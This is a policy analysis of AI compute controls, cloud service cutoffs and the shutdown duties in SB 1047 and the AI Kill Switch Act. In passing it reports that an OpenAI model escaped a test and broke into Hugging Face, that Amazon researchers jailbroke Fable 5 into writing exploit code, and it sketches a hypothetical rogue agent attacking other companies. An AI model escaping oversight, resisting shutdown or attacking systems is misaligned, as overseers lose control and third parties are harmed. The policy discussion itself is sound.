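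Rental prices have fallen slightly. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, a drop of 7 percent, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power. A year earlier the price was $4.55. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said Asian providers were offering spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. He also said prices had started falling in October, before BIS announced the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

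A neocloud would lose much more from idle chips than from lower prices. A chip rented all year would earn about $4,600 less at the November price than at the October price. If the chip sat idle all year, the neocloud would lose the full $63,000 of rent. With 5,000 chips, it would lose $23 million if it found replacement customers at the November price and $315 million if it found none.

Some owners are selling the hardware instead. CNBC reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s apparently intended for data centers with Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the new rules had directly caused the increase in listings (Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*).

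Nvidia's own exposure to the rule is harder to estimate. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before, according to company accounts cited by the Financial Times. But the subsidiary also records some revenue from Taiwan and China, so the figure doesn't measure sales to Southeast Asia, let alone to data centers with Chinese tenants.

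Nvidia may also be able to sell many of the chips to someone else. Even after the drop, B300 rental prices were 58 percent higher than a year earlier, which suggests other customers still want the chips. A neocloud that has built a data center around a Chinese tenant has fewer options. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can enforce strict rules while its partners bear most of the cost, except where it has guaranteed a neocloud's revenue.

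The restrictions could also encourage smuggling. Renting gave Chinese companies a way to use Nvidia's chips without paying smugglers, and some may now decide to pay smugglers' prices. In October a B300 rack that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Chinese chip makers can't easily fill the gap, since Tom's Hardware puts their supply at up to 3.5 million chips this year against demand of well over 5 million.

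Chinese developers may have trouble renting chips elsewhere. Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, but the rule applies there too. If those were B200s, which each have a score of 36,000, a lease of 8,000 would be about 24 times the limit.

### Why a chip maker polices its customers

The US government can't easily inspect a data center in Thailand or fine its owner, but it can penalize an American company for shipping chips there. The November rule therefore makes the supplier responsible for finding out who rents the chips. The supplier asks the data center, which has to ask its tenants. If a tenant won't say who owns it, the data center risks losing its next delivery of chips.

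This explains how Nvidia came to oversee its customers more closely than the proposals it resisted would have required. The Chip Security Act's location checks, which Nvidia's trade association opposed, wouldn't show who was using a chip. Yet Nvidia now reportedly limits how much business its partners can do with Chinese companies, and cloud providers in Southeast Asia must enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies authorized to buy its AI chips by more than half this year, according to TechRadar.

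Nvidia's reported 51 percent requirement came months before the rule, so legal liability isn't the whole explanation. The threat of legislation seems to have been enough to prompt it. The sellers' total refusal of Chinese tenants fits the liability explanation better, since it came after the rule and matches the incentives the rule created. A seller that refuses all Chinese tenants has much less to check than one that accepts a few, which has to work out who owns those tenants, what they do for other companies and whether the data center shares work with another site.

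Private enforcement of this kind is fast, but it is hard to challenge. A neocloud can apply to BIS for a license, which the agency says it will consider case by case, but it has no similar way to contest what a sales representative told it over the phone. Suppliers also have little reason to risk a sale that is probably lawful, because they could be penalized for making it, while the customer loses the business if they refuse. Private enforcement can therefore block much more than the government's rule does.

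### Where the rule stood in early December

The rule was in force by early December 2026, but BIS can still revise it. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The deadline for existing data centers falls less than a month after the comment period ends, so many of them will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

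On December 3, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, still described the license requirement and its 12 million limit as announced. Companies needed to know, among other things, what counts as a "significant" amount of existing business and which prohibition the 90-day license would exempt them from. BIS's legal authority also remained in question, and it is the most obvious basis for a court challenge.

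Governments in the region may add their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A neocloud in Malaysia may soon have to account for the same chips to Nvidia, the US government and the Malaysian government. Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions.

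## Service cutoffs and customer trust: Microsoft in Europe and Anthropic in June 2026

When American trade groups warned in 2024 that monitoring would drive foreign customers away, they didn't name anyone who had threatened to leave. Service cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence. In 2025 a war crimes prosecutor, an oil refiner and an Israeli intelligence unit all lost Microsoft services. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. No AI system was out of control in any of these cases, and the companies used ordinary account controls rather than a purpose-built kill switch. But the customers lost service because of someone else's decision, which is what cloud providers warn about when they oppose kill switches.

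### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

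Microsoft disputes this, though its explanation has varied. It reportedly said at first that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Later that month Microsoft told The New York Times that the decision to suspend Khan's email followed consultation with the court, and that it had since changed its policies, according to a summary of the report by Satariano and Smialek (2025). The company also apologized to a British parliamentary committee for inaccurate evidence about its dealings with the court, but maintains that the court decided which users had access,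 according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

Most of these accounts are consistent if Microsoft kept serving the court while one sanctioned official, Khan, lost his account. It is still unclear who decided to cut him off. Even if the court agreed to it, its agreement wouldn't mean much if the alternative was losing all of Microsoft's services.

European critics drew conclusions before they had the details. Techzine reported that the episode had added to fears that Trump could use American technology companies as a "kill switch" for Europe's digital services.

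### An Indian refiner and an Israeli intelligence unit

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent. Days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. It restored the accounts about a week after suspending them, which ended the case before the court decided whether the suspension was lawful.

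Nayara's lawsuit supports the companies' fear that a customer will sue over a cutoff. It gives little idea of what a company might have to pay, since there was no ruling. It also shows that rules made by governments other than Washington can lead an American provider to suspend a customer.

Microsoft's next cutoff was its own decision. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had withdrawn some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He said reviewers had found evidence in Microsoft's own business records that supported parts of the report, without reading the customer's data. The review is an example of how much a provider can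 learn about a workload from outside it, although journalists had already told the reviewers what to look for.

The withdrawal didn't satisfy Microsoft's critics. In December 2025 a coalition of international law experts and human rights groups wrote to Smith and to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They warned that Microsoft could be liable for its past and continuing services to the Israeli military, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*. Within six months, Microsoft had faced both this warning and a customer's lawsuit for stopping a service.

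### Microsoft's promise to Europe

Microsoft had made its main promise about cutoffs on April 30, 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email. European governments were already worried that Trump, who had threatened tariffs and talked of taking over Greenland, might use access to American servers as leverage. When Smith presented the promise at an Atlantic Council event, he called an order to suspend Microsoft's European operations "exceedingly unlikely."

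The first part of Microsoft's promise was to contest in court, promptly and vigorously, any order from "any government anywhere in the world" to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft would also write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Smith said this would make it legally binding on Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries, according to Technology Record.

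The last part was a plan for European partners to keep Microsoft's services running if a court required the company to suspend them. Microsoft said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give those partners the legal right to use it. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centers, which would operate under European law.

In *Microsoft's "European digital commitments"*, Arman Borghem (2025), who works for the rival European cloud provider Cleura, calls the promise "the appearance of meaningful action." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the promise does have a basic weakness. Microsoft is an American company and can't promise to win against its own government, and a European board doesn't change which country's courts have power over the parent company. Directions on Microsoft (2025) was also unsure whether the commitments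 were "more theatre or reality," and pointed out that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud once they depend on it.

The promise also covers only an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and Microsoft could disconnect one official without suspending those operations. The contract clause is for national governments and the Commission, so the International Criminal Court wouldn't automatically get it, and neither would the hospital in the earlier example if it had only an ordinary business contract.

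### Making room for an emergency

A kill-switch agreement could conflict with this promise. Suppose the developer in the example rents its 5,000 chips from Microsoft in France, and one of its AI agents starts breaking into other companies' systems. The US government then orders Microsoft to cut the developer off. The agreement would be useless unless Microsoft obeyed quickly, perhaps within minutes.

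If "cloud operations in Europe" means Microsoft's whole European business, the promise does not cover the order, which affects only one customer. But under that reading, the promise would give almost no protection to anyone who fears being treated like Khan, so European governments have good reason to insist on a broader reading.

Even if its promise to contest the order is read broadly, Microsoft could keep it by cutting the developer off first and suing afterward. Under California's recommendations, courts would also review a shutdown after it takes effect. The continuity plan is harder to reconcile with a shutdown because it is meant to keep services running after Microsoft has lost in court. A European partner that carried it out faithfully might restart the developer's machines with the rogue agent still on them.

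An emergency exception would therefore have to bind the partner as well as Microsoft. It could let Microsoft stop only a named workload during a confirmed attack and forbid the partner from restarting it. The stop could expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The exception could exclude sanctions and diplomatic disputes, so it wouldn't have applied to Khan or Nayara. A European government could plausibly accept such a clause, since the government would also want a rogue agent stopped. TSMC may have accepted ASML's remote switch for a similar reason.

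It is difficult to decide who should confirm the emergency. If the US government can do so alone, it could also use the exception in a political dispute, but if a European authority must agree, the US can't count on a quick shutdown. Requiring both to agree would work best for an attack already visible in both the US and Europe, and badly for a warning based on secret or disputed evidence, such as the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

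### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

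The government gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the cause was a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

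Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud, and its report led to the directive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon could test Fable 5 in the same way as any other user, so it was not in the position cloud providers often describe, of being unable to judge what their customers' models do. That description is mostly true when a customer runs a private model on rented machines.

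Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These results deserve some caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the finding it was testing had taken its best product off the market. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that before issuing the order, the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

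Two weeks of talks followed. More than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse its decision (Stan, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, 2026). On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also made the model slightly less useful to customers because it blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

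### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The directive didn't order a general shutdown.

The customer identification that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 wouldn't have solved this, because a Texas company with a verified American owner may employ French engineers. Its software may also send requests to a model automatically for whoever is using the software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace all such connections and described the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

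A kill-switch agreement could cause similar collateral damage if it targeted a group of people the provider couldn't identify. An order to stop a particular model or account would be much easier to carry out accurately.

### What the cloud providers did

The cloud providers that resold Fable 5 switched it off within hours. AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. on June 12, about four hours after Anthropic received the directive. Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions," according to IsDown's copy of the notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day. In an editor's note, GitHub (2026) apologized for the disruption and told customers that other Claude models were still available.

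Customers had no useful notice. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows that Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, the head of Indusface, an Indian security company, complained that Anthropic had revoked the technology "inside ninety minutes." Some users may well have lost access before the status page changed. The State of AI, a small news site, reported that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model.

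AWS and GitHub both attributed the cutoff to Anthropic, and neither said it was acting on an order it had received. A cloud provider in this position can simply tell angry customers that the supplier withdrew the product. It would have a harder time justifying a cutoff if a kill-switch agreement required it to decide for itself that a model was dangerous.

The episode also showed a limit to the protections that cloud providers sell to foreign customers. When AWS (2026) launched Fable 5, it advertised that one way of buying the model would keep data within AWS's infrastructure, and it offered a choice of regions. Those features control where a customer's data goes, but they couldn't keep the model running once Anthropic withdrew it. Microsoft's European promise wouldn't have helped either, because the government had sent its order to Anthropic and Microsoft's data centers in Europe were still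 operating.

Service through the cloud providers came back quickly. On June 30, Anthropic promised to restore access as soon as possible on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for building with AI models. The next day, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found Fable 5 working on AWS, as it describes in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

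### Who got their money back

Anthropic apologized to customers on June 12 and thanked them for their patience on June 30, but neither announcement mentioned compensation. According to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*, customers who had upgraded their plans after June 9 could cancel for a partial refund. Tech Jacks Solutions gave a deadline of June 20 and warned that the offer conflicted with Anthropic's usual no-refund terms. Both are minor outlets, so the details are uncertain.

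The suspension also cut short a launch offer for paying subscribers by ten days. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in their plans until June 22. When the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. The company later gave some of them free credits, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* ties these to a July pricing change, not the suspension.

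A refund would have been worth little to business customers who paid by use. GitHub, for example, charged for Fable 5 by usage, so customers wouldn't have run up charges while it was off. Their losses would have come from interrupted work and the time engineers spent switching to another model. Neither AWS nor GitHub offered to cover such losses in its notice.

### Did customers leave?

Some of Microsoft's customers turned to alternatives. Khan moved to Proton Mail because he had lost his account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the trust objection, since most of the court's staff still had their Microsoft accounts. The court apparently decided to switch before further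 sanctions could disconnect more of them.

The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit also left, moving its recordings off Microsoft's servers soon after the newspaper exposed them. We can learn less about kill switches from this case, because the unit had reason to expect Microsoft to enforce its terms, and a customer breaking the rules will naturally look for a provider that doesn't know about the violation or doesn't object to it.

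Other departures are harder to attribute to the cutoffs. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 email accounts off Microsoft's software in October 2025, but it had announced the plan in 2024. Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that local providers had about 15 percent of European cloud sales, roughly the same share as in 2022. That estimate came too soon after the dispute over Khan's email to capture much of a response, but it shows that few customers had left during several years of European speeches about digital independence.

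Large companies seem to want protection without giving up American technology. In May 2026, a year after the dispute over Khan's email, the French defense company Thales signed a partnership with Google Cloud to deliver a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and the Spanish telecom company Telefónica signed a similar one for Spain. A sovereign cloud gives a local company or government more control over the service. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes both deals and quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research center. She thinks most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of full independence, though they worry about independence more than before.

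Microsoft would not have offered in April 2025 to sue its own government, and put that offer in contracts, unless it thought important customers needed reassurance. So the trust objection has some force even when customers stay. A provider that joined a kill-switch agreement would have to explain how it fits with that clause to the governments that had just received it.

In the first days, the response to Anthropic's suspension consisted mostly of predictions. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called it a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back domestic companies such as Mistral AI. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. SiliconANGLE predicted that Anthropic would lose substantial revenue and that the ban would almost certainly put off some investors. None of them identified a customer that had cancelled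 a contract. A company moving to another supplier would have had little reason to announce it that week, and most customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which was too short a time to become dependent on it. Greenberg Traurig's advice to review vendor arrangements suggests that lawyers expected some contracts to change, but it doesn't show that any did.

Some signs suggest that demand survived. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft made Claude generally available to businesses on Foundry on June 29, while Fable 5 was still off. After Fable 5 came back, subscribers complained that Anthropic was limiting their use of it, and the company extended the included allowance from July 7 to July 12 and then to July 19, according to The Free Press Journal. The complaints show that these subscribers still wanted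 the model. But individual subscribers can switch models in minutes and have much less to lose from another cutoff than a hospital that has connected a model to its records.

Anthropic was more definite about the drawbacks of monitoring. To detect misuse of Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, whereas the other Claude models on GitHub involved no data retention. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to accept the retention before anyone could use the model. On June 12, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers." It didn't quantify this, and it kept the requirement because it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks.

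## Shutdown duties in bills: SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline, apparently because it had no clearer power to order a shutdown. Two bills have tried to write shutdown duties into law. California's SB 1047 would have required both AI developers and operators of large computing clusters to be able to stop a model. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would also let the government order a shutdown. But it covers companies that offer AI models to others, so it appears to exclude companies that only rent out machines.

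### The cluster duties in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill dealt mainly with developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. A separate section gave duties to anyone who operated a "computing cluster."

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a cluster as a set of machines suitable for training AI, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The machines also had to be connected, directly or through other machines, by network links of more than 100 gigabits a second. Biden's 2023 order had used the same link speed for its reports on large clusters. A cluster of H100s would need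 100,000 connected chips to qualify, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. But the bill didn't say what kind of arithmetic to count, and in 8-bit arithmetic 50,000 might have been enough. A neocloud that owned only the 5,000 chips in the earlier example would have been far below either figure.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details, email address, phone number and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed its account, with the time of each visit. Each time the customer used that much computing power again, the operator had to verify the information and repeat the assessment.

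"Enough computing power" is vague because the bill set no time limit. Five thousand H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If a customer used that many chips in a much larger cluster, the operator would have had to decide whether they were "enough" despite taking so long to reach the threshold.

The Commerce Department's proposal from the same year would have made providers report only foreign customers' training runs. SB 1047 covered Americans too, but didn't require automatic reports. The operator would have kept its records for seven years and given them to California's attorney general on request. BSA's main legal objection to the federal proposal was that it conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. That objection could have applied to the attorney general's requests too, since the act also restricts what providers can give to state governments. SB 1047 partly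 dealt with this through a clause that made it inapplicable where federal law preempted it. An operator could therefore have refused a request that broke the federal law, though it might have needed a court to agree.

### A switch without instructions

SB 1047 also required each operator to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models" under such a customer's control. The June 2024 version covered only resources used to train a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Under the final text, a provider with a large enough customer would have needed a way to stop that customer's chatbot as well as its training runs.

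Cloud providers can already do this by suspending the customer's account, so the requirement would have been a small burden. The bill didn't say when they should use the switch. Developers would have had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the cluster section contained neither requirement. In the example, the developer would have had to consider the hospital before cutting off its own model, whereas the cloud provider would not.

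The bill didn't let any state official order a shutdown either. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a company that violated the law. An operator that cut off a customer on its own judgment would have had no special protection if the customer sued, because the bill left existing legal rights and remedies in place.

Operators would have faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a $10 million cap on related violations. At $2 per chip per hour, a customer with 20,000 chips pays its provider $40,000 an hour, so the maximum first fine would have equaled 75 minutes of rent. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which might have been much larger. Developers would have faced fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent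 for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

### Objections to the cluster duties

An industry coalition attacked the bill's "intrusive and unreasonable" customer checks and kill switch requirements in letters on August 23 and in September 2024. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, published the August letter, in which the coalition complained that operators would have to collect personal data from prospective customers and predict what those customers intended to do.

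The complaint about personal data was weak, at least against the final bill. Operators could have limited what they collected, for example by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. Providers need most of the other information to invoice customers.

The complaint about prediction was stronger, since a customer can lie about its plans. But the coalition misdescribed what operators had to predict. The September veto request, also published by CCIA (2024), quoted the bill as requiring operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final text used "train," as did the committee's summary in June. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a duty to identify everyone who planned to deploy one would have involved many more customers. The bill also didn't forbid operators to serve customers who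 planned to train a covered model. It only required operators to make the assessment and keep a record of it.

*SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice, another technology trade group, objected to the bill's use of "average market prices of cloud compute" to measure cost. Large customers usually negotiate their own prices, with incentives and discounts for long contracts. The objection was fair, because the bill's $100 million threshold decided which models it covered. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour, but less than $100 million at any price below about $1.44. Two analysts who chose different averages could therefore have disagreed about whether the same model was covered. The bill let the developer make a reasonable estimate, which reduced the developer's legal risk, but a cloud provider would have had to guess what its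 customer had estimated.

The June version of the bill would have interfered with pricing much more directly. It still required cluster operators to publish uniform price schedules and banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. These rules were probably a bigger commercial threat than the kill switch to cloud providers that negotiate each large contract separately, but the final bill dropped them.

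The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly on behalf of developers. It said developers would have to build shutdown features into their models and might be liable for what other people did with those models, which would discourage them from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. The committee responded by narrowing the definition of a full shutdown to exclude modified copies outside the developer's control. It also said the shutdown capability could be in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself. These changes helped developers but made the scheme depend more on the people who control the hardware.

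Newsom's main complaint in his veto message was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He didn't single out the cluster duties. In 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which has no customer checks or shutdown duty for cluster operators. Its central requirement for emergencies is that developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state recommendations that Newsom's office summarized in November 2026 would bring shutdowns back in a stronger form by letting the state order one.

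### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. They cited as one reason an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier.

The other reason they gave was the June order to Anthropic. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut Anthropic's models down. That order may have influenced the drafting more than OpenAI's disclosure did, because the bill's text is dated July 13, probably before the disclosure.

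The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at the prevailing US cloud price as determined by the Department of Homeland Security. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent of peak speed. If the price halved, the same money would buy twice as many operations, and some models could drop below the threshold. SB 1047 avoided this by using the price at the start of training. The federal bill doesn't specify which date's price applies.

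A company is a "covered entity" only if it operates such an AI system, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar means. It must also, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to do the following:

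- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down completely

Under the bill's text, the department would only have to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's office describes the bill in more definite terms, saying it would "authorize and establish" a graduated response, from slowing a system down to stopping it. The hospital in the example would be much better off with an earlier version of the chatbot than with none, but the bill doesn't guarantee that the developer would have one ready.

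### When the government could order a shutdown

The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. One kind of covered incident is unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which don't require physical or financial harm, include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and pursuit of a goal the developer or operator didn't intend.

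These definitions may not have covered either of the incidents that the sponsors cite. The bill excludes behavior during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's model escaped from a test. OpenAI could argue, though weakly, that the model's attack on another company's systems was still part of the test. The definitions also require that a company offer the technology to others, so it is unclear whether they cover models that a developer has built but not released.

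The bill fits the Anthropic case even less well. Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody reported deaths, large losses or a model pursuing its own goal. An official might argue that Fable 5 had behaved contrary to Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, but Amazon's work could also count as structured testing. Even with the bill in force, the government might well have needed export law again.

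The bill also would not ensure that officials heard about an emergency in time to act. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, even if the incident was urgent. California's SB 53 handles this better, with a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats. The federal bill's sponsors could fix the problem by adding one sentence.

### Obeying first and appealing later

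A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm its compliance to the department. The department would then verify compliance, with an on-site inspection if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for a decision. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order during its review, but it doesn't set the court a deadline, and the order has no expiry date.

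Some delay in hearing appeals is unavoidable, because a shutdown that waited for a court could come too late to matter. The companies' better objection is that the introduced text would neither compensate a company that loses revenue under a wrongful order nor protect it from customers who sue over the interruption. The department would consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply only when setting a fine.

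Ordinary violations, such as failing to maintain the required switch, would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. Violations of the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the $500 million revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems, so the maximum emergency fine would be more than 14 times its daily AI revenue. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual AI revenue would earn more each day than that fine.

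| Annual revenue from covered AI systems | Revenue per day | $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |

A developer earning $50 billion a year from one model could lose $137 million a day by obeying a shutdown order and pay $20 million a day for ignoring it. It would still have strong reasons to obey, because the Justice Department could ask a court to enforce the order and openly defying a national security agency would badly hurt its business. But the fine alone would deter small companies much more than the largest ones, whose models are probably the most capable. A fine based on revenue, or on the cost of training as in SB 1047, would avoid this imbalance.

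### Which cloud providers the Act would cover

A cloud provider that only rents chips to a developer probably isn't a covered entity, because the developer operates the AI system and offers it to the hospital. Someone could argue that a data center is a "system that incorporates" the model, but the provider would be covered only if it also offered the model to others.

AWS and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude through their own hosted services, so for those sales they could meet the first two conditions. They would be covered if they also earned at least $500 million a year from the technology. The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another or shares an owner with it, so Amazon's minority investment in Anthropic probably wouldn't make the two companies combine their revenue.

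Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith who advises AI companies, reads the bill similarly. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she says it targets developers of the most advanced models and "the initial systems builders" who incorporate those models into other products. She thinks this makes it slightly broader than earlier state bills, but doubts it would reach ordinary business customers.

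The table compares the two bills' treatment of the companies in the earlier example.

| Company | SB 1047, final text | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model above the threshold | Shutdown capability and safety plan | Shutdown capability and emergency orders, if it earns $500 million |
| Provider renting out a very large cluster | Customer checks and shutdown capability | Apparently not covered |
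| Provider selling a developer's model as a hosted service | Cluster duties only, where they apply | Probably covered, if it earns $500 million from such models |
| Neocloud with 5,000 connected H100s | Not covered | Apparently not covered |
| Chip maker that only sells chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hospital using the chatbot internally | Not covered | Not covered |

The Act could still come to cover providers that only rent out machines. The department would have to update the definition of a covered entity by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Among other things, it would have to consider whether to cover businesses that could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security. Officials could plausibly say that about any company with 100,000 advanced chips. A court might reject a rule that stretched Congress's definition too far, but companies would have to challenge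 the rule and win.

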